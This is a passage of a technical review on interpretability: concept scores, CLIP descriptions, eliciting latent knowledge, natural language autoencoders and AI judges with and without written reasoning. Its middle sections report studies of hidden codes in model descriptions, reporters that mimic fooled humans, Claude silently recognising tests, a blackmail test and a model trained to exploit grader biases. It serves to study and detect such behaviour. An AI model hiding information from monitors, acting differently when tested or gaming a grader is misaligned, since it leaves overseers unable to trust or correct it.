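The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case because it had learned to compensate for wrong concepts. The fixed rule uses the concepts as given, so it exposed the errors. Concept accuracy was also misleading for Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description. It often missed concepts that were present, but any one object lacks most of the possible shapes, colours and textures, so a model can be right most of the time by answering "absent". Grounding DINO may do better in a real kitchen, because it was trained on photographs and these objects were plain shapes on a white background.

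Random labelling errors did almost no harm because they cancelled out during training, but consistent errors did not cancel out. If a labelling model applies the label "boat" to every picture containing water, the new layer will learn to detect water under the label "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a way to spot unreliable concept scores without concept labels for the new task. They train a classifier to distinguish the pictures used for learning the concepts from the pictures in the task. The better it can do this, the less reliable the concept scores are. In their tests, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors.

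### Do the descriptive words matter?

A similar problem arises when the concepts are phrases. CLIP, a 2021 model, converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, and can classify a photograph by finding the class name whose list is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers improved its accuracy by adding descriptions from a language model, so that "apple pie" became "apple pie with crispy brown crust". In 2023, Roth and colleagues found that nonsense phrases such as "a food that is 34mfqr5" also improved accuracy. Averaging over several versions of a prompt reduces the effect of quirks in any single version, whatever the added words mean.

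Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, tried to separate the effect of the descriptions' meaning from the effect of averaging. They also developed a selection method that keeps, for each class, the descriptions that CLIP scores higher on sample pictures of that class than on pictures of similar classes. When every prompt included the class name, accuracy was as follows:

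| Text for each class | Bird species | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 51.7% | 62.8% | 61.9% |
| Name and language model's descriptions | 52.6% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Name and random words or broad categories | 52.4% | 66.3% | 63.3% |
| Name and selected descriptions | 56.3% | 68.6% | 63.3% |

The language model's own descriptions were no better than random words overall. Selected descriptions helped with birds and flowers but not with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures.

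The researchers then removed the class name from the descriptions, so that a description such as "crispy brown crust" no longer repeated "apple pie". With no weight on the name, the language model's descriptions identified 3.5% of the birds and the selected ones 41.5%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the selection method first uses class names to shortlist three species. Randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.4%, about what guessing among all 200 species would give, but guessing from a shortlist of three could be right up to a third of the time. The selected descriptions did better than that, so they contributed something.

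It is less certain that the phrases helped because of what they mean. The method keeps a phrase if CLIP's score for it separates the classes, whether or not the phrase is true of them. When Ma and colleagues had the method select from a random pool, accuracy on flowers still rose from 62.8% to 66.1%, compared with 67.1% when it selected from a language model's descriptions. Most of the gain on flowers therefore did not require sensible descriptions. Meaning seems to have mattered more on a set of textures, where accuracy was 43.1% with class names, 44.7% with phrases from the random pool and 47.0% with phrases from the language model. Like a leaky concept score, a phrase chosen this way can separate the classes for reasons that its plain meaning doesn't convey.

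### From concept lists to sentences

A narration resembles a list of hard concepts because it uses words like "handle" or "rim" without attaching scores like 0.6 or 0.9. This closes the route by which numerical scores most easily leak information, but it also hides the model's confidence.

But a narrating model's choice of wording can carry a hidden code. "The robot grasps the cup by the handle" and "the gripper is holding the cup's handle" describe the same grasp. A model with four interchangeable phrasings could convey up to two bits by choosing among them, and one bit is enough to reveal whether the cup will slip. The code would work only if the judge had learned it, which is most likely when the two are trained jointly to get the verdict right. FOREWARN's narrating model learned from sentences people had written, so its training did not reward such a code. If designers do train the two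 jointly, one way to check for a code is to paraphrase the narrations and see whether the verdicts change.

The yes-or-no probabilities in Semantic World Models are closer to ordinary concept scores and could leak in the same way. But nobody trains that system's weights on verdicts, so training can't tune the final sum to use a 60% answer about the handle as a sign of a slip.

Sentences can cover details that a fixed list of concepts leaves out. A model that describes outcomes in sentences can mention oil or a crack in the cup without anyone adding a new concept and retraining the judge. But it's harder to interpret what a sentence omits. A list has an entry for "touches the inside of the cup" even when the answer is no, whereas if a sentence doesn't mention the inside of the cup, the judge can't tell whether the fingers are outside it or the model left that detail out.

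Correction is easier in one respect, since anyone can edit a sentence. But the facts in a sentence can depend on each other. If a person changes "handle" to "rim" in the narration "the robot holds the cup securely by the handle", the word "securely" stays, although the model may have written it only because it predicted a grasp at the handle. It is safer to have the model describe the predicted outcome again, given the corrected fact, than to judge the edited sentence.

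The fixed-rule test transfers well to narrated predictions. A judge trained on one model's narrations may learn to compensate for that model's habitual mistakes, as the trained classifiers did, and its accuracy then won't show how wrong the narrations are. A person, or a language model that has never seen that model's narrations, will read a word like "handle" in its ordinary sense. If such a reader does much worse than the trained judge on the same narrations, the words probably don't mean what they appear to mean.

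## Translating a model's internal states into text

Anyone who can see where a robot's gripper was can check whether a narration uses "handle" in its ordinary sense. Checking is harder when the prediction is recorded only as a latent state, which people can't read. The internal states of language models present the same problem, and most attempts to translate such states into text have used language models rather than robots.

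### A translator or an imitation of a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, uses camera images and a planned series of actions to predict what the cameras will show. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good. But some actions could interfere with the cameras, so that the video shows the diamond in place after a thief has taken it. The predictor's latent state might still distinguish this from a real success, since information about the interference would help it predict the video. The designers therefore want a second model, the reporter, to read the latent state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

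The reporter is trained on answers that people give after watching videos. Two very different reporters could reproduce those answers. A direct translator reports what the latent state contains about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Wherever people answered correctly, both reporters fit the training data perfectly. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading. Adding misleading videos to the training data makes the problem worse, because people who are fooled will label them wrongly, and the human simulator fits the wrong labels better.

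*Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) explains the difference between direct translation and human simulation using two models of the world, the predictor's and the person's. Direct translation would map the contents of the predictor's model onto the person's. The human simulator translates only the observations, then uses the person's model to infer whatever the cameras didn't show.

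Rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the latent state does not ensure that they translate it, because answers can change with the latent state without translating anything in it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that could use the latent state as a source of random numbers to pick, more or less arbitrarily, one of the situations consistent with the video.

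FOREWARN has a mild version of this problem because its narrating model learned from descriptions people wrote of recordings. If the cup hid the fingertips from the cameras, people would have described what seemed to be happening, and the model would have learned to do the same. Checking the narrations against the same recordings wouldn't reveal any resulting mistakes.

### Natural language autoencoders

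In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed and tried a method at Anthropic that doesn't need anyone to label the internal states. Their autoencoder is a pair of models, one that compresses an internal state into a few short paragraphs of English and one that rebuilds the state from that text.

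The input is an activation, the list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one word or word fragment. A describing model receives the activation and writes the text. A rebuilding model receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Both start as copies of the language model under study. If h is the activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

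L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

The average covers many activations and the different texts that the describing model might write for each one. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

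Untrained copies wrote nonsense because the describing model had never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both models on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The describing model learned to write the summary when given the activation, and the rebuilding model learned to produce the activation when given the summary. This brought the score to about 0.3–0.4.

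In the main stage, the two models trained together. The rebuilding model learned by ordinary regression. The describing model learned by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text led to a smaller error by the rebuilding model. A penalty kept the text close to its initial style. The scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The main stage doesn't use anyone's beliefs about the activation, so it doesn't directly reward a human simulator. But the initial summaries do depend on an outside observer, because Claude wrote them from the text alone. Neither stage checks whether a sentence about an activation is true.

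### What the descriptions got right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation had made it clear. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the conversation would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that they contained anything that couldn't be inferred from the conversation.

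An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

The method may also reveal things that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming. The descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic either lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

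The descriptions can also miss something the model has just written. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the descriptions of activations at neighbouring words didn't mention the suspicion. The absence of something from a description is therefore poor evidence that the model has no information about it.

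To find out whether the described content affects behaviour, the researchers edited a description and rebuilt the activation from both versions. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested it would rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If Δ is the difference between the two rebuilt activations, they replaced the model's real activation h with

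h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. This worked about half the time. Some of the successful completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In a second experiment they changed a description to say that even numbers would be penalised instead of rewarded, and the model more often gave the odd number that the user had requested. Random changes of the same kind had less effect. That experiment is fragile, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not reappear through Anthropic's public service.

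### How often the descriptions were wrong

The descriptions also contained many invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained only the carrot couplet. Another described a text about Korean historical records as naming a chronicle that it never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the rebuilding improved.

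Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states and compare them with the original text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or thing and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. A reader could therefore rely on a description to distinguish a text about Korean history from a recipe, but not to identify which king the text discussed.

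Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Repetition is useful evidence, but weaker than it seems, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same model describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

The researchers also tried using the rebuilding model as a fact checker, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The result for any single claim was too noisy to be very useful.

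All these rates are for claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model is doing with that text, and nobody has measured how often those are wrong. Anthropic advises readers to look for themes and confirm findings by other methods.

### Looking for hidden signals

Training rewards any text that lets the rebuilding model recover the activation, even a code that people can't read. In early runs without the initial summaries, some descriptions became gibberish while the score kept rising. Readable text could also contain a subtler code, for example in the order of its paragraphs, which would be a form of leakage.

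Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting the descriptions without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or rearranging their points lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising them or removing contradictions lowered it much more, but those changes remove information along with any code.

Dingeto (2026) ran similar tests in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no better than a mismatched activation and 1 means perfect rebuilding.

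| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the words that carry meaning | 4% |

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a separate model reword descriptions from a released autoencoder for a Qwen model. A typical rewording did 2.1% as much damage as substituting the description of another conversation. One rewording in twenty did more than 25% as much, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

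So these systems show little sign of hiding much information in their phrasing. But they can also hide information in the claims themselves, which paraphrasing preserves. Dingeto demonstrated this with small models trained on artificial stories, where he knew the correct content of every activation. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Changing either false word made the rebuilding worse, so the rebuilding model had learned to use "market" and "mirror" as signals for something else. A faithful paraphrase would keep both words and therefore wouldn't remove the code.

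Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of the standard training method. Dingeto exposed them by substituting a separately trained rebuilding model. Where there was a code, the original rebuilding model depended on the stated word in 53% to 89% of cases, compared with 8% to 23% for the independent one. True claims remained useful to both. To check whether a narrating model and its judge have developed a code, a designer should therefore replace the judge with an independently trained one as well as paraphrase the narrations.

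### Identifying a state without describing it

Even when a description isn't written in code, it can be false and still allow accurate rebuilding. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence may pick out an activation without correctly stating what the activation does. Suppose a description says that a state is active around words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the state. If so, deleting the remark about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one, would barely change the score.

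They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had not represented the state, the answer would probably not have changed in this way, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation. Rebuilding an activation from the words "the Lone Star State" does not test what the activation contributes to the answer.

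Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can reply that their rhyme experiment did change the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the rebuilding score. They make a similar point about descriptions suggesting that a model recognises a test. More realistic questions might make these descriptions less common because the model is less likely to infer that it is being tested, or because a state that represents artificial-looking text is less active. The experiments show that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not whether "the model believes this is a test" is the right description of it.

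Their argument is conceptual, and the size of the problem depends on how sensitive real rebuilding models are to false claims. Denamganaï measured this sensitivity using 40 conversations. For each one, the rebuilding model converted several candidate descriptions into activations, and Denamganaï checked which was closest to the real one. The original description was a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was a closer match than copies of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error, based on 35 usable conversations, runs from 47% to 73%.

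In one conversation, the false description replaced "trademark" with "copyright". On average, false claims like this increased the rebuilding error, measured as an angle between lists of numbers, by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Substituting another conversation's description increased it by nearly 24 degrees. The score therefore penalised a true account in different words more than a false account in nearly the same words.

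Denamganaï's test relies on the original description being true, but these systems invent many details. If the original claim was false, there is no reason to expect it to produce a closer reconstruction than the false claim that replaced it. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the rebuilding model would distinguish a claim known to be true from a false one. The test also compared the model's output with the real activation, an advantage no human reader would have.

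Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time and checked whether the rebuilding became noticeably worse. It did for about 2% of them (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on what counts as noticeable). The 2% is a lower bound, because when a topic was definitely present, the same approach detected it only 28% of the time. The result still suggests that most specific claims in the Qwen descriptions contribute little to the score, which leaves little room for a code in those claims.

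Many of the details may not have been in the activation. A simple classifier applied to the activations recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correction for guessing, and the general subject about 18% of the time. The describing model has learned to write confident, detailed paragraphs, so it supplies details even when the activation doesn't contain them. A better rebuilding model wouldn't solve this, because it can't penalise a false detail when the activation doesn't contain the true one.

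Denamganaï also describes an experiment in which other researchers first trained an autoencoder on deliberately false summaries. After the main training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an autoencoder that had started on ordinary summaries. An AI judge considered 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and 7.6% of the second's. The second had started at 21%, so training on the rebuilding error made its claims less truthful. The experiment used a small Qwen model, and its result differs from Anthropic's, where the rate of false claims stayed steady. But better rebuilding didn't make the claims more accurate in either case.

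Šekrst and Geld propose three changes in how people use these descriptions. Researchers should test a sample of claims about what a state does by altering the state and observing the model. They should report those claims separately from the words that only identify the state. They should also publish the rate of false claims about the input text and treat it as a minimum for the rate among claims nobody can check. The last proposal is a sensible precaution, although there is no evidence yet on whether claims nobody can check are false more or less often than claims about the input text.

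### Training the model instead of the reader

Dingeto's proposed remedy is to leave the describing and rebuilding models alone and train the model under study so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. While that model learns its usual task, small classifiers try to read the chosen facts from one layer, and their errors count towards the training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

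Here w sets how much the classifiers matter. Their answers are facts from outside the model, such as whether a particular word appeared earlier in the text. After training, new classifiers check whether the facts are really readable.

This worked almost perfectly with the artificial stories. New describing models stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and the codes disappeared. It worked only partly on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. When a new describing model stated that one of the chosen words had appeared, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the extra training. A classifier could read the information, but the describing model often failed to put it into words.

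Dingeto therefore recommends using the classifier to check the text. Given a true and a false claim about the chosen words, the classifier on the specially trained model scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a classifier on the ordinary model. In a harder test, an adversary replaced true words with the false ones that kept the rebuilding score highest. The classifier on the specially trained model still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while the one on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

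The method has several drawbacks. Making 64 words readable had no measurable effect on the model's ordinary predictions, but making 512 readable noticeably worsened them. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. The method did not help with words outside the chosen list, so, as with a concept bottleneck, someone has to decide in advance which facts will matter. A fact can also be readable without influencing what the model does, so a correct description of it may not explain why the model acted as it did.

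### Whether a description reveals more than the input

A description of an activation is of little use if reading the model's input is just as informative. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) tested for this problem in two methods older than natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without training the model for the task, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. Both had done well on questions such as which currency a country uses, given activations from a text that mentioned the country.

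The researchers gave the same questions to a model that received the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1, it answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38%. With a Ministral model, it answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. They also trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text often worked about as well as the original methods. A model that describes activations could therefore, in principle, succeed by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge.

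To separate the two models' knowledge, researchers taught the studied model facts about invented people that were unknown to the describing model. When the people's attributes were also invented, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist, Patchscopes and LIT got every question wrong. In the reverse experiment, where only the describing model had learned the facts, it still gave the taught answers in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and question. Guessing explains part of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes counts as right if any of several attempts is right. It is also unclear how well the activations contained the invented facts, because a simple classifier recovered them only 18% to 38% of the time in a related test.

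These results don't apply directly to natural language autoencoders, whose describing model receives a single activation and no question, but they suggest caution about one of Anthropic's strongest results. In that experiment, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% without it. The describing model had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same documents about those biases. It may have supplied some of that knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activation. This matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what influenced a particular answer, but hardly at all to one who only wants to know what the model has learned.

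Denamganaï cites an analysis by Audrey Anurin as another reason to suspect that the descriptions largely summarize the input. Anurin found that one model's rebuilding system could use descriptions written for a different model, though it lost roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from the main training. Text about something peculiar to one model's processing would be less useful to another.

FOREWARN passes a test of this kind. Its narrations were far more accurate than those of the model without a world model, so they contained information about the outcome that a narrating model couldn't work out from the input alone.

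### Rebuilding as a check on predicted outcomes

A robot's designer could check narrations the same way, by training a model to rebuild the world model's latent state from the sentence. None of the autoencoder experiments involved a robot, but the loss formula shows which faults such a check could detect.

Leaving a fact out of the narration raises the rebuilding error by the amount of latent-state variation that the fact would have explained. As an invented example, suppose the cup's final position explains 30% of the variation, the place where the gripper holds the cup explains 2%, and the full narration explains 70%. If the rest of the narration gives no clue to the missing fact, omitting the final position lowers the explained share to 40%, and omitting the grasp place lowers it to 68%. The check would easily catch the first omission but could easily miss the second, even though the grasp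 place is what matters to a guest drinking from the cup. The check could also penalise a narration for leaving out the lighting, if the lighting changes many of the numbers in the latent state. It would miss any fact that the latent state doesn't encode, such as whether the cup is hot.

False statements are harder to catch, because rebuilding rewards consistency and not truth. Suppose handle and rim grasps are equally common and the narration names the right one with probability q. Representing a handle grasp as +1 and a rim grasp as −1, the best guess after reading "handle" is 2q − 1, and the share of the variation in grasp place that the word explains is

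(2q − 1)²

At FOREWARN's accuracy of 82%, the score is 0.41. A narrating model that was right 18% of the time would also score 0.41, and one that always swapped the two words would score a perfect 1, because the rebuilding model would learn that "handle" means the rim. Dingeto's rebuilding model similarly learned that "mirror" meant something else.

The designer can prevent this by training the rebuilding model on correct descriptions written by people and then leaving it unchanged, so that "handle" keeps its ordinary meaning. Consistent swaps would then raise the error. A single wrong word about the grasp place would still have little effect if that place accounts for only 2% of the variation, and Denamganaï's results suggest that harmless differences in wording could hide the effect. Adding "securely" to a narration might not change the rebuilt state at all. An accurate description of a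 wrong prediction would also pass the check.

Rebuilding is therefore better for finding large omissions across many narrations than for approving any one of them. When the safety of a grasp depends on a particular detail, a separate classifier that reads the detail from the latent state is a more direct check. The designer could train the world model to keep that detail readable, as Dingeto did with words. The classifier still needs correct labels. If people label recordings in which the cup hides the fingertips, the classifier may learn what those people assumed, like the human simulator watching the vault. Touch sensors on the gripper would be a better source of labels because they record contact that the cameras miss.

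## AI judges with and without written reasoning

When a narration is accurate, the judge still has to work out what it means for the goal. The judge can give a verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Nearly all the evidence on whether writing out the reasoning makes verdicts more accurate comes from judges of written answers, not judges of predicted outcomes.

### The standard test

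To measure how written reasoning affects an AI judge's accuracy, researchers use a set of questions, each with two answers, and know which answer is better. The same judge evaluates every pair twice, once writing out its reasoning before the verdict and once giving only the verdict. The researchers then compare its accuracy with and without reasoning. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders.

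Some models have a built-in thinking mode that researchers can switch off. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), a paper on scoring an agent's progress, uses a prompt that requires an immediate score based on "first-order intuition", and varies the reasoning effort setting for some models. These methods aren't equivalent, because a thinking mode comes from special training and can produce very long reasoning, while a request for a brief explanation produces a few sentences.

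### Evidence that reasoning helps

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues ran this test in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) on three small Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in four groups. The table shows accuracy without and with reasoning.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
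| 0.6 billion | 64% / 83% | 45% / 47% | 48% / 48% | 52% / 70% | 52% / 62% |
| 1.7 billion | 86% / 93% | 47% / 60% | 72% / 72% | 66% / 87% | 68% / 78% |
| 4 billion | 95% / 96% | 60% / 79% | 84% / 88% | 77% / 96% | 79% / 90% |

The average gain from written reasoning was about ten points at every model size, but the tasks that improved differed by size. The smallest model gained 19 points on ordinary chat and only 2 on hard chat, where it did worse than guessing with or without written reasoning. The largest gained 1 point on ordinary chat, where it had little room to improve, and 19 on hard chat.

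Reasoning made little difference on safety questions, such as whether a model was right to refuse a request. A list of criteria raised the largest judge's accuracy on these questions to 95% without any reasoning. The list also helped the middle-sized judge but not the smallest. When the hard part is knowing the rules, giving a judge the rules may help more than having it reason for longer.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency instead of accuracy, using a test called SAGE. Thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time. The researchers counted how often a judge's verdict on a pair changed when the answers swapped places, and how many verdicts would have to change to remove contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The answers came from six models of varying ability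 in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

The judges normally explained their verdicts. When the researchers forbade this, most became less consistent on both sets. On the hard set, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters became 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. The paper suggests that stronger judges depend less on explanations. But when both models gave explanations, DeepSeek-V3 was less consistent than the Qwen3 model on that set, failing the swap test on 47% of pairs compared with 41%, so ability may not be the reason.

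The judges' inconsistency on SAGE had a correlation of almost 0.9 with their error rates on questions with known answers, so the loss of consistency probably reflects some loss of accuracy. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be consistent but often wrong.

### How reasoning can erase a slight preference

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports an experiment in which reasoning often made AI judges less accurate. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Most people use only the most likely score, but researchers can also average all the scores, weighted by their probabilities.

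Suppose a judge scores two narrated plans for serving the cup, and plan A is slightly better. These numbers are invented:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, no reasoning | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7 | 7.1 |
| Plan B, no reasoning | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7 | 6.7 |
| Plan A, after reasoning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 7 | 7.0 |
| Plan B, after reasoning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 7 | 7.0 |

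Without written reasoning, plan A has the higher average score, even though the two plans' most likely scores are tied. The spread of scores can reflect several arguments the judge might make about each plan. Once the judge writes one of them, the score depends only on that argument. If it writes the most likely argument for each plan, both get a 7 and the preference for A disappears.

If the judge instead picked its arguments at random, in proportion to the original probabilities, A would win 47% of the time, B would win 17%, and the rest would be ties. Averaging the scores from many separate pieces of reasoning would restore the preference but take more compute. In this example, the judge learns nothing new about the plans by reasoning. If it did, the benefit could outweigh the lost spread.

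GPT-4o's scores narrowed in this way. On RewardBench, their standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points without an explanation to 0.3 with one. The next table shows the judges' accuracy when the researchers used averages instead of the most likely verdict. The judges either scored each answer separately or chose between the two.

| Judge | Scoring, with explanation | Scoring, without | Choosing, with explanation | Choosing, without |
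|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Judges that scored answers separately were an average of 6.5 points more accurate when they didn't write an explanation. The gain was only 1.4 points when just the most likely score was counted, so most of the benefit came from information that users don't see if they read only the final score.

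The three smaller judges did need explanations to choose between two answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing answers is harder for these judges, so the reasoning helps more than losing the spread hurts. Even so, all four judges were most accurate on RewardBench without an explanation, and the smaller ones reached their best accuracy when they scored each answer separately.

These results are compatible with the ten-point gain for the Qwen 3 judges. Those judges chose between answers using a trained thinking mode, while this experiment used brief explanations from models without one. The loss of spread matters most for systems that use a judge's probabilities, such as Yuan and colleagues' robot, which asks for help when no option clearly stands out. Calibration can adjust the threshold for asking, but it can't recover a preference that is missing from the probabilities.

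### When reasoning is worth the cost

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters judging with and without written reasoning on three collections of answer pairs. Reasoning helped most with maths and coding. It made little difference on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Individual cases suggested that reasoning helped when the judge had to check steps, changed nothing when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. The researchers therefore trained a program to decide, for each pair, whether reasoning was worth the extra computation.

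*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found a different result for maths. It tested how well small models judged whether a solution was correct, allowing either a ten-token verdict (a token is a word or word fragment) or up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On maths, 8 of the 13 models tested both ways did better with the short verdict, while on general tasks 8 did better with reasoning. The largest gain from reasoning was on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, where Qwen3-4B improved from 71% to 95%.

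The maths results probably differ because Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, so the judges only had to compare two numbers. The judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* had to find the mistake themselves. The quick prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, and the researchers' marking considered only that answer. A judge that reasoned could therefore be marked wrong for objecting to a faulty step in a solution with a correct final answer.

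Written reasoning often helps larger judges less. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that take images as input, found that it helped smaller models more. At about 30 billion parameters, it didn't significantly improve InternVL3.5, and it made Qwen3-VL better at judging reasoning problems but slightly worse at judging open-ended ones.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as judges of 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. Accuracy averaged 96.5%. Switching between low and default reasoning effort changed it by only 0.1 percentage points on average, while switching models changed it by 1.2 points.

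That doesn't mean reasoning was useless, because the judges could still do some at the low setting. They also had the correct answers. For 553 of the 600 items, the researchers took the judges' own majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made at both settings would have counted as correct.

### Mistakes that survive reasoning

A judge can notice a problem while reasoning and still ignore it in the verdict. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source supported its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of people surveyed.

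The models identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time when they were shown that source alone and asked to review it. But in the discussion, they gave the source more weight because it included the statistic. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Three Claude models questioned the margin in only 15% to 29% of their written reasoning, and when they did, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious, then settled on an estimate of 52–55%, close to the source's 49% and far from the 82% the others supported.

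The researchers then told the models exactly which statistical checks to make. Models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less, which the researchers describe as blanket scepticism. That description is too harsh for some models, whose trust fell more when the statistics were impossible. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the suspect source), GPT-5.4's reliance on the suspect source fell by 0.22 when its statistics were impossible and by 0.04 when they were valid. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drops were 0.39 and 0.18.

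A robot's judge could likewise overlook an implausible claim when comparing six narrations, even if it would notice the claim when reading that narration alone. Checking each narration separately before the comparison might help, as long as the judge must then discard any that fail.

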